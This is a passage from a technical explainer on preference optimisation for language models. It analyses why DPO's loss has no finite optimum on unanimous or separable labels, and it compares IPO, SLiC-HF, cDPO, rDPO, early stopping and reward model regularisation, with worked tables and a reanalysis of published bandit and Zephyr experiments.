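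DPO can minimise its loss while the preferred responses remain very unlikely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses DPO for a policy with a separate parameter for each response. In that setting, if no response wins one pair and loses another, any policy that gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response a probability above zero is a global minimum of the loss. Each preferred response can therefore have a probability of one in a billion, while the rest of the probability goes to text that appears nowhere in the data. The paper concludes that β can slow the approach to such a solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

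### When the loss has a finite optimum

For a single prompt and a policy that can take any form, minimising DPO's loss is the same as maximising the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the implicit reward as each response's score. Long before language models, statisticians worked out when that likelihood has a maximum, and their result applies directly to DPO.

In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the condition for the Bradley–Terry likelihood to have a maximum. Hunter (2004) states it for competitors in a sport in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. For every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten a member of the other. If one group has won every match between the two, doubling the strength of all its members makes the recorded results more probable, and so does each further doubling, so the likelihood has no maximum. In DPO,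 doubling a response's strength adds log 2 to its implicit reward, which adds (log 2)/β to its log-probability margin over each response in the other group. A larger β makes each increase in the margin smaller, but the likelihood still has no maximum.

The condition is easier to check on a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. A finite optimum exists if and only if following the arrows can lead from any response to any other, a property that *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls strong connectedness. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits an even earlier proof to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. It also notes that nobody can check the condition until the comparison results are known.

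Two responses satisfy it only if each has won at least once, so a pair with a single label never does. With three responses the outcome depends on how the labels fit together. Suppose each pair among A, B and C gets one label. The labels can form a strict order, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They can also form a cycle, in which C beats A instead. Give the responses implicit rewards of 2k, k and 0, and add up the DPO loss over the three pairs:

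| k | Loss on the strict order | Loss on the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 10.01 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 20.00 |

In the strict order, spreading the rewards further apart always lowers the loss, so k grows without limit and the policy approaches one that always answers A. In the cycle, the three reward gaps (A over B, B over C and C over A) must add up to zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, the total loss is lowest when the three gaps are equal, so they must all be zero. The policy then stays at the reference model for every value of β.

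DPO has a finite optimum on the cycle only because it assigns each response a single score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a predictor that can assign any value to each pair separately. Its optimum is the log-odds of each preference, which would be infinite for all three pairs in the cycle. The risk for DPO therefore comes from perfectly consistent labels, which contain no contradictions to keep the differences between scores finite. For example, if one person ranks ten responses from best to worst, the ranking produces 45 consistent comparisons and DPO has no finite optimum.

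Random labels also usually form a strict order. If people have no preference among A, B and C, each of the eight possible sets of three labels is equally likely, and six of them are strict orders. So in three cases out of four, minimising the loss moves the policy away from the reference model without limit, even though the reference model would be the ideal policy.

Between these two extremes, part of the solution can be finite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort every pair of competitors by whether a chain of wins connects them:

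| Chains of wins | Fitted probability that the first beats the second |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Between 0 and 1 |
| Only from the first to the second | 1 |
| In neither direction | Anything, since the data don't determine it |

Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and C has lost once to A. The fitted preference between A and B is even. Because C has no wins, that one loss is enough to push its score down without limit, and the optimal policy never produces it. In preference data for language models, most responses appear in very few comparisons, so a large share of them will have no recorded wins. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that DPO's optimal policy is undefined when there are too few constraints.

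Theorems about DPO often exclude unanimous preferences by assumption. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, which they explain rules out infinite rewards. Wills and colleagues assume that preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) assumes that some policy attains the minimum of the loss on the data. These assumptions are reasonable for a proof, but a dataset with one label per pair violates the *LatentCP-DPO* assumption whenever the policy can fit every label.

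### A loss that stops pushing

The divergence occurs because the logistic loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. SLiC-HF's hinge loss, without its cross-entropy term, is instead lowest at a raw margin of δ, whatever the size of the majority. If every label favours A, the loss is zero at δ and at all larger raw margins, so a policy that starts below δ has no gradient pushing it further once it reaches δ.

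With two responses and δ = 1, as Zhao and colleagues used, the policy gives the favoured response a probability of σ(1), or 0.73. A single wrong label therefore leaves the better response with a probability of 0.27, compared with 0 at DPO's optimum. The strict order among three responses also has a finite solution. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 bring the hinge loss to zero and give A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

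A finite margin does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model. If the reference model gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%, a single label preferring A still raises A's probability to 73%. The hinge loss does not depend on the reference model, so the cross-entropy term has to keep the policy close to it.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses, each defined by a convex function. They trace each method's regularisation to the design of that function, and find that this regularisation differs subtly from the KL penalty in RLHF. When preferences are unanimous, the important property of the function is whether it ever stops decreasing.

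### How a reward model can protect the policy

The argument so far also applies to RLHF. RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels with the same logistic loss, so the optimal reward gap for a unanimous pair is infinite. A policy that fully optimised this reward would never give the losing response.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this overfitting in practice because its reward models underfit and never reach that optimum. Their reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. The reward models that Huang and colleagues trained for a single pass fit this description. Their scores had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, and a gap of one standard deviation corresponds to a preference probability of only 80% to 87%.

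Deliberate regularisation works in the same direction. Azar and colleagues point to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early and influential application of the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices through the Bradley-Terry loss. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards:

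- They trained an ensemble of reward models on resampled data and averaged the normalised predictions.
- They penalised large network weights (an ℓ2 penalty), and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some domains they also used dropout.
- They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips is.

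The assumption about random answers looks like the natural cure for infinite rewards, but on its own it isn't one. It changes the predicted preference for a reward gap g to

0.05 + 0.9 · σ(g).

For a unanimous pair, the loss still falls as g grows, though towards 0.051 instead of zero, so the optimal gap is still infinite. The assumption also enlarges some finite gaps. For an 80% majority, the optimal gap rises from 1.39 to 1.61 because the model treats part of the dissent as error. For a majority above 95% but short of unanimity, the gap rises from a finite value to infinity.

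The 10% assumption limits the influence of mistaken labels. In the plain loss, a label that contradicts a large reward gap adds more loss as the gap grows, so a few mistaken labels can distort the whole model. With the 10% assumption, the loss on such a label never exceeds −log 0.05, or 3.0, but the optimal gap is still infinite. Training towards a target of 95% for every preferred response would make the optimal gap finite, at 2.94.

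The weight penalty also makes the optimum finite. A simple version adds 0.005 · g² to the loss for a single unanimous pair, where g is the reward gap. The total loss is then lowest at g = 3.36, and β again controls how far the optimal policy moves from the reference. With a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.97 at β = 1 and 0.58 at β = 10. Without the penalty, both probabilities would be 1.

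Adding the same term to the DPO loss, with βm in place of g, would have the same effect. RLHF's protection in this example therefore comes from having a separate stage at which to limit the rewards, not from having a separate network. Engineers can stop training the reward model after one pass, freeze it, and then train the policy for as long as they like against finite rewards. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same thing, so training the policy for longer also inflates the rewards.

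Azar and colleagues attribute RLHF's robustness to underfitting of the reward model, but they do not test this explanation. Their experiments compare DPO with IPO and include no reward model. Underfitting also protects only against overfitting to deterministic preferences. An underfitted reward model can still score unfamiliar text far too highly, as happened in several of the failed PPO runs.

### Early stopping

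DPO training can also stop early, a standard remedy that Azar and colleagues mention. Early stopping is more effective than an optimum at infinite margin might suggest, because the gradient of −log σ(βm) shrinks roughly as e^(−βm) once the margin m is large.

Consider again one unanimous pair and a uniform reference, and describe the policy by a single number, the log-odds of A. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives A these probabilities:

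| Steps | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 10,000,000 | above 0.999999 | 0.99999 | 0.83 |

At β = 10, A would need about 10^20 steps to reach 0.99, so no real training run would come near the optimum in the last column. β doesn't change the optimum, which is the same in all three columns, but it still has much of its usual effect in practice because it changes how close a run gets to that optimum.

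At each point in training, the policy is the exact optimum for some group of raters who are not unanimous. After 1,000 steps at β = 10, βm is 6.9, which is the optimum for a 999-to-1 split, and the probability of 0.67 matches the corresponding entry in the earlier table. Stopping early therefore has the same effect on this pair as assuming that a few unseen raters would have disagreed.

The values in the β = 0.1 column change slowly at first because β also scales the gradient. A small β makes the early steps smaller but lets the margin eventually grow much larger. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) examines this double role of β and finds the same coupling in several related methods. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, progress slows less than the table suggests, so stopping early matters more.

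### Pairs that share parameters

A real policy doesn't have a separate parameter for every response, so a label on one prompt can also affect the margins on others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with one long response, one short response and one label, and 800 of the labels favour the long response. Suppose also that the policy has only one adjustable number, its margin m in favour of long responses, which is the same for every prompt. The average loss is then lowest at a finite margin, where σ(βm) = 0.8. Although every pair looks deterministic on its own, the 200 labels that favour short responses keep the shared margin from growing without limit.

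If the policy instead has a separate margin for each prompt, it can fit all 1,000 labels perfectly, including the 200 that favour the short response, and every margin grows without limit.

In *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, Albert and Anderson (1984) call data completely separated when some setting of the weights classifies every observation correctly. Scaling up those weights then always improves the fit, so no finite estimate exists. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* treats this as an occasional nuisance and illustrates it with a tiny dataset. Separation is likely to be the norm for a language model with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of preference pairs, because the network has enough capacity to memorise every label.

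The network can memorise individual labels only if pairs repeat during training. During a first pass through the data, each pair is new to the policy and its label is a fresh draw from the raters' opinions. The average update therefore follows the loss for the true preferences, which has a finite optimum when people disagree. In the small experiments that accompany Azar and colleagues' argument, the policy trained on each of three pairs about 54,000 times. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs used each comparison once.

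The proof therefore describes the limit that training approaches if it continues indefinitely and the policy can fit every label. It does not establish how close a large network gets to that limit in one or a few passes over the data, or whether the network learns shared patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, before it starts to memorise individual labels.

A single pass over the data doesn't remove the problem when the true preference is itself deterministic, as it may be between a correct sum and an incorrect one. The loss for the true preferences then has no finite optimum either. Driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero is arguably right in this case, but that probability may move to another wrong answer that no rater has seen.

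## How does IPO keep the policy near the reference model?

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, uses the preference probability as the reward, whereas DPO in effect uses its log-odds. A unanimous preference then counts as 1 instead of infinity, so the KL penalty can still offset it and keep the policy near the reference model. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in the same paper as their criticism of DPO, and derived a loss that, like DPO's, trains on stored preference pairs.

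### A reward between 0 and 1

Let g(y) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to a response sampled from μ, the distribution behind the dataset. With Ψ(q) = q, the ΨPO objective becomes

E[ g(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this as the RLHF objective with the expected preference probability as its reward, although it samples the rivals from the reference model instead of μ. A laboratory could train a reward model to predict g and then run PPO, but Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of both.

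The optimal policy has the familiar form

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

Because g(y) lies between 0 and 1, exp(g(y)/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does its average, Z. The optimal policy can therefore raise or lower the probability of a response by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 1.1 at β = 10, 2.7 at β = 1, and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 1/β. DPO has no such limits, because its implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains.

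### From the optimum to a squared error

Write s(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and h(y, y′) for s(y) − s(y′), the margin of y over y′. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy and subtracting one response from another removes Z, as it did for DPO:

h*(y, y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)] / β.

DPO's next step is to pass the margin through a sigmoid and fit the labels by maximum likelihood. Azar and colleagues instead treat the formula as a system of equations, one for each pair of responses, and measure how far a policy is from solving them:

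L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y′) − [g(y) − g(y′)]/β )² ],

where y and y′ are independent samples from μ. The optimal policy solves every equation, so its loss is zero.

Nobody knows g, and estimating it for even one response would take comparisons with many rivals. The dataset does contain labels, however. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. Azar and colleagues show that the loss

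E[ ( h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/β )² ]

differs from L(π) only by a constant, so it leads to the same policy.

This is surprising because the two losses have different targets for a single pair. Suppose A and B are the only responses, μ samples them equally often, and everyone prefers A. A always beats B and ties with itself, so g(A) is 3/4, g(B) is 1/4, and the correct margin of A over B is 0.5/β. The label gives a target of 1/β when A comes first in the pair and 0 when B comes first. These two targets average to the correct margin of 0.5/β.

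The general proof works in the same way. If we expand both squares, the h² terms are identical, and the terms without h don't depend on the policy. Only the cross-terms remain. With the labels, the cross-term is

E[h · I] = E[s(y) · I(y, y′)] − E[s(y′) · I(y, y′)].

For a fixed y, the label averages to g(y) over all rivals y′. For a fixed y′, it averages to 1 − g(y′), the chance that y′ loses. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, we can rename y′ as y in the second term, which gives

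E[h · I] = E[s(y) · g(y)] − E[s(y) · (1 − g(y))] = E[(2g(y) − 1) · s(y)].

The cross-term in L(π) is the average of [s(y) − s(y′)] · [g(y) − g(y′)], which equals 2E[s(y)g(y)] − 2E[s(y)]E[g(y)]. Since g averages to one half, this simplifies to 2E[s(y)g(y)] − E[s(y)].

The proof assumes that both responses are independent samples from one distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer violates this assumption. IPO still has a finite target for such a pair, but its solution may not maximise the objective from which IPO was derived.

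Using individual labels also explains why the identity is the natural choice of Ψ. Any bounded function would keep the reward finite, but each label is either 0 or 1. If a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair, applying Ψ to each label would give an average of Ψ(0) + [Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)] · p. This is linear in p, so the result would be IPO with a different β.

### The final loss

Each stored pair counts twice, once in each order. With m as the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one, the average of the two terms is

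½ [ (m − 1/β)² + m² ] = (m − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss for one pair:

(m − 1/(2β))².

The published version of the paper also multiplies this by β, which changes the size of the training steps but not the minimum. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the equivalent form (βm − 1/2)².

The later survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the loss as (βm − 1)², which has its minimum at m = 1/β, twice the original value. This is the target for the pair in its winning order alone, without the m² term from the reverse order. The survey's formula at β = 0.1 therefore has the same optimum as the original at β = 0.05.

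In the earlier example, the preferred response started at a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one at −38. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. When the log-probabilities reach −39 and −41, the margin is 4 and IPO still increases it. At −38 and −66, the margin is 30. DPO would still increase it slightly and SLiC-HF's hinge loss would be flat, but IPO reduces it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO's regularisation to the quadratic shape of its loss. Among the convex losses that Tang and colleagues describe in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, only IPO's rises on both sides of its target.

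### Two responses again

If a share p of the labels favour A, they pull its margin over B towards 1/(2β), and the rest pull it towards −1/(2β). The average squared error is lowest at

m = (p − 0.5)/β.

With a uniform reference model, this gives A the following probabilities. The last column repeats DPO's result from the previous section.

| Share preferring A | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 | DPO, β = 10 |
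|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.507 | 0.535 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 1 |

Raising agreement from 99% to 100% hardly changes the IPO policy, and a large β keeps it near the reference model in every row.

Part of the difference between DPO and IPO is scale. Near an even split, the log-odds are about 4(p − 0.5), so at the same β DPO's margin is about four times IPO's. Setting β = 1 for DPO and β = 0.25 for IPO makes the comparison fairer. For an 80% majority, DPO's margin is then 1.39 and IPO's is 1.2, so the methods nearly agree. For a 99% majority the margins are 4.60 and 1.96, and for a unanimous pair they are infinite and 2.

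IPO also limits the damage from a single label. In the earlier example with β = 10 and a true preference of 80%, DPO's optimum scored −5.5 after one correct label and −6.9 after one wrong one. IPO's optimum scored 0.71 and 0.67, close to the best possible 0.72. This protection weakens as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, one wrong label leaves the better response with a probability of 0.007.

IPO can still memorise labels. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that for a log-linear policy, whose scores are linear in its parameters, IPO reduces to ordinary linear regression with a target of 1/(2β) for every pair. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 prompts, 800 labels favour the longer response. If the policy has one margin for all the prompts, the regression sets it to 0.3/β in favour of the longer response. If each prompt has its own margin, the regression sets each one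 to 1/(2β) in favour of the response its label prefers, including the 200 where that is the shorter response.

A finite target can also be too small to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target for the raw margin is the reference model's own raw margin plus 1/(2β). In the pair above, the reference model's raw margin is −2. At β = 0.5, the target is −1, so a policy with zero loss still gives the rejected response a higher probability. If the reference model's margin is −20, perhaps because the rejected response is much shorter, β has to be below 0.025 to reverse the order. Keeping the policy near the reference model therefore conflicts with correcting the reference model's mistakes, and a single β sets the trade-off for every pair.

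### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on small bandit problems, where the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions without a prompt. In the main tests, the policy had three actions and one parameter for each. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, using batches of nine pairs sampled with replacement. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, and the confidence intervals were too narrow to see easily in the plots.

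In the first dataset, D1, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with one label for each pair. DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tried. IPO did so less and less as β grew. Its exact optimum is easy to calculate. The average preference for A is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 5/6, and the averages for B and C are 1/2 and 1/6. With a uniform reference model, the margins of A over B and of B over C are both 1/(3β):

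| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.322 |

Minimising the sampled loss on the three labels gives the same margins, so the derivation agrees with the reported behaviour here. Apart from relabelling the actions, the only other possible outcome of three labels is a cycle, which Azar and colleagues did not plot. With a cycle, both IPO and DPO would leave the policy at the reference model.

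The second test concerns an action that never wins. As printed, its dataset, D3, contains only two labels, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignored the reference model regardless of β, while IPO lowered the probability of the unobserved action gradually, depending on β.

These results can't come from the dataset as printed. Both losses depend only on the margin between A and B, and C's parameter cancels from that margin, so neither loss has a gradient on it. Noise from the random batches can push A and B slightly apart, but C's probability should stay close to its starting value under either method.

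The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but its printed list may be missing a third label, in which B beats C. This is a guess based on the paper's statement that the dataset leaves the pair A and C unobserved, which would make more sense if the data included a comparison of B and C. With the third label, DPO's optimum would give C a probability of zero for every β. IPO's would give it 0.003 at β = 0.1, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.32 at β = 10. These probabilities match the reported behaviour.

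The last experiment uses four actions, and the preferences among the first three form a cycle. The table below shows the probability that each action is preferred to each of the others, followed by the exact optimum of each loss when every pair is equally common and the reference model is uniform.

| | vs y1 | vs y2 | vs y3 | vs y4 | Average | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
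| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 0.117 | 0.0002 | 0.249 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 0.035 | below 0.0001 | 0.237 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.064 | below 0.0001 | 0.243 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 0.783 | 0.9998 | 0.271 |

Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO picked y4 but DPO picked y1, because y1's 99% win rate against y2 skewed DPO's result. They also report that DPO failed to stay near the uniform reference model as β grew. DPO's exact optimum contradicts both claims about DPO, since it puts y4 first and is almost uniform at β = 10.

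The ranking follows from setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero. At the minimum, each action's average win rate predicted by the implicit rewards equals its average win rate in the data. An action with a higher implicit reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the implicit rewards rank the actions by average win rate, as IPO does. If both actions in each pair are independent samples from one distribution, the reference model is uniform, and DPO has a finite optimum, then DPO and IPO favour the same action at their exact optima. Using the average log-odds from the ΨPO formula doesn't help either, since y4 scores 0.82 and y1 scores 0.60.

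An unbalanced dataset could produce the reported disagreement. If the pair y1 and y2 were more than about 22 times as common as every other pair, DPO's optimum would rank y1 first, while IPO's would still rank y4 first. A small sample of labels could also favour y1 by chance. The paper doesn't report how often each pair was sampled, so this experiment is weak evidence that the two methods choose different actions. The case for IPO depends on D1, where the arithmetic confirms the result.

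The best action also depends on which other responses are in the data. If y2 made up 70% of the sampled responses and each of the others made up 10%, y1's average would be 0.79 and y4's 0.73. IPO would then favour y1, even though y4 beats every other response 75% of the time. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* counts it as an advantage that IPO's derivation needs no Bradley-Terry model. The drawback is that the reward for a response is its average success against a particular set of other responses.

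### Responses missing from the data

Azar and colleagues prove that if μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses, the optimal policy is the only local or global minimum of L(π) among policies that also cover those responses. They write the policy in terms of one score per response, which makes the loss a quadratic in the differences between scores. Only adding the same constant to every score can leave the loss flat, and this doesn't change the policy because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

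For a finite dataset and a policy with one score per response, IPO needs only a chain of comparisons connecting all the responses to have a unique solution, regardless of which response won each comparison. DPO also needs wins in both directions, so D1 has a unique IPO solution but no finite DPO solution.

The condition on μ matters because the loss doesn't constrain the total probability of responses that μ never samples. In the paper's counterexample, the reference model gives three responses equal probability, but μ samples only the first two, so the loss fixes only the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose people always prefer the first and β = 1, which makes the target ratio e^0.5, or about 1.65. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 then has zero loss, and so does a policy that gives them 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99.

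*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* criticises IPO because its loss keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but doesn't keep either probability close to its original value. DPO has the same weakness, as the earlier three-response example showed. A preference dataset usually contains two responses per prompt, while the reference model can produce an enormous number. IPO's bound of e^(1/β) on each response applies to the optimal policy, which such a dataset doesn't determine. The loss does guarantee a finite optimal margin for each stored pair.

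### Label smoothing

A smaller change to DPO also makes the optimal margin finite. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. The resulting loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(βm) − ε log σ(−βm).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this method, conservative DPO or cDPO, to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell. The slope of the loss is β[σ(βm) − (1 − ε)], which is zero when the implied preference equals 1 − ε. The optimal margin for a unanimous pair is therefore

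m = log[(1 − ε)/ε] / β.

At ε = 0.1 the logarithm is 2.20. With a uniform reference model, the preferred response in a unanimous pair then gets these probabilities:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | above 0.999999 | 0.900 | 0.555 |
| IPO | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

β controls the policy again, so fixing the problem doesn't require IPO's new objective. For a unanimous pair, IPO's margin equals that of cDPO with ε = 0.38, since log(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5. That would be a lot of smoothing, but perhaps not an absurd amount. According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels. The methods also treat overshooting differently. Past its target, cDPO's backward pull never exceeds βε, while IPO's keeps growing with the margin.

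Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters sometimes answer at random sounds like the same idea, but it left the optimal reward gap infinite. Chowdhury and colleagues' derivation shows how the two are related. If a share ε of labels are flipped, the exact negative log-likelihood of a label is

−log[ (1 − ε) σ(βm) + ε σ(−βm) ].

When ε is 0.05, this is Christiano and colleagues' loss. Moving the logarithm inside the weighted average gives the cDPO loss, which is an upper bound on it. The cDPO loss rises again once the margin is too large, so its finite optimum comes from the approximation, not from the noise model.

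Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO is biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Their correction, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

[ −(1 − ε) log σ(βm) + ε log σ(−βm) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss has the right average over many noisy labels, but it makes the problem with a single unanimous pair worse. As m grows, the second term goes to minus infinity, so the loss has no lower bound. The gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at ε = 0.1, whereas DPO's falls to zero. The guarantee applies to log-linear policies and data with good coverage, conditions that a large network able to memorise each pair does not meet.

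### One target for easy and hard pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that IPO treats easy and hard pairs too much alike. IPO gives every recorded pair the same target, βm = 1/2, which corresponds to a true preference of 62% under the Bradley-Terry model. If 55% of people prefer one response, the true reward gap is 0.20 and IPO's target exaggerates it. If 99% do, the gap is 4.60 and the target shrinks it to about a ninth. Rho accepts that the fixed target curbs overfitting on easy pairs but considers it too conservative on more informative ones.

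The objection holds for individual labels, but not for IPO's optimum when the labels show the disagreement. The optimum is βm = p − 0.5, so a 55% majority gives βm = 0.05 and a 99% majority gives 0.49, nearly ten times as much. The policy can learn this difference from several labels per pair, or from similar pairs that share parameters. However, IPO still hardly distinguishes a 99% majority from a 99.99% one.

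A uniform target also has some justification when each pair has only one label. The label doesn't show whether the majority was 55% or 99%, so any method that treats pairs differently needs other information. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels, which record an estimated preference probability instead of a win or loss. Its conservative version of IPO weights the losses for the two orders by this estimate. If the estimate is q, the target becomes (q − 0.5)/β, which varies from pair to pair. But a soft label alone doesn't guarantee a finite margin. The paper's main method multiplies the margin inside DPO's sigmoid by 2q − 1, which weakens the push on pairs with q near 0.5 but leaves their optimal margin infinite.

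Rho's own method, MADPO, first trains a reward model to estimate the gap for each pair, then weights each pair's DPO loss to amplify small gaps and dampen large ones. It beat DPO and IPO in Rho's summarisation tests. But it brings back the separate reward-modelling stage that DPO removed, and a positive weight doesn't change where a loss has its minimum. For a pair with only one recorded label, the weighted loss still never reaches a minimum. Amplifying pairs with small gaps also amplifies label noise, because when the true preference is 55%, the recorded label contradicts the majority 45% of the time.

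### β and the size of the training steps

β also affects how fast the policy learns, as the early-stopping example showed. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* demonstrates this with a model of 4 billion parameters, trained by plain gradient descent on a preference dataset called HelpSteer3. At the start of training, the gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. A smaller β should let the policy move further from the reference model, yet the final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and with a much smaller β the policy barely moved at all.

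The paper explains this with a simple stopping rule. Suppose that training has no further effect on a pair once the gradient with respect to its margin falls below some small value t. DPO then stops at

m = log(β/t − 1)/β.

When β is below 2t, the policy stays at the reference model. The margin it reaches is largest near β = 4.6t and shrinks above that.

The paper lists IPO as an exception, because its gradient has no factor of β in front. But this depends on which printed version of the loss an engineer uses. All three have the same optimum, and applying the same rule to them gives:

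| Loss | Push at the start | Margin where training stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β/2 | log(β/t − 1)/β |
| IPO as (m − 1/(2β))² | 1/β | 1/(2β) − t/2 |
| IPO as published, β(m − 1/(2β))² | 1 | (1 − t)/(2β) |
| IPO as (βm − 1/2)² | β | (1 − t/β)/(2β) |

In the published version, the starting push is the same for every β, and a smaller β always allows a larger margin when t is below 1. The version in the last row shares DPO's defect because the policy doesn't move when β is below t.

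The paper's remedy rescales DPO's loss so that β no longer affects the step size. This keeps DPO's optimum, so the optimal margin for a unanimous pair is still infinite. The paper's analysis is more relevant to comparing the methods. At β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, the first step of plain gradient descent is 2, 20 or 200 times as large for IPO as for DPO, depending on the version of the loss. Adam offsets much of this difference, but a fair comparison should still tune the learning rate and β separately for each method.

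## Does this overfitting appear in language models, and does IPO prevent it?

Azar and colleagues trained policies only on bandit problems with three or four actions. They considered these experiments enough to prove that IPO learns better than DPO from sampled preferences, but left language models to future work. In October 2023, the same month they posted their preprint, a team at Hugging Face released Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO until it had memorised its labels, which did not hurt its benchmark scores.

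Later experiments found that DPO can make a language model worse, but the decline often began before training had repeated any pair. IPO seems to reduce the decline, at least in larger models. Neither loss controls which other responses gain probability when both responses in a pair become less likely.

### A model that memorised its labels

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 had scored four answers from several models. The team used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and chose the rejected response at random from the other three.

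This procedure produces the kind of data that Azar and colleagues warned about, with one pair per prompt and one label per pair.

Tunstall and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, using a β of 0.1 and three passes over the pairs, or about 6,000 updates with batches of 32. After one pass, accuracy on the training pairs was perfect, which they called strong overfitting. But scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, did not fall, and they released the model trained for all three passes. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, higher than the other 7-billion-parameter models compared, and won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Longer DPO training did harm the model when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one pass.

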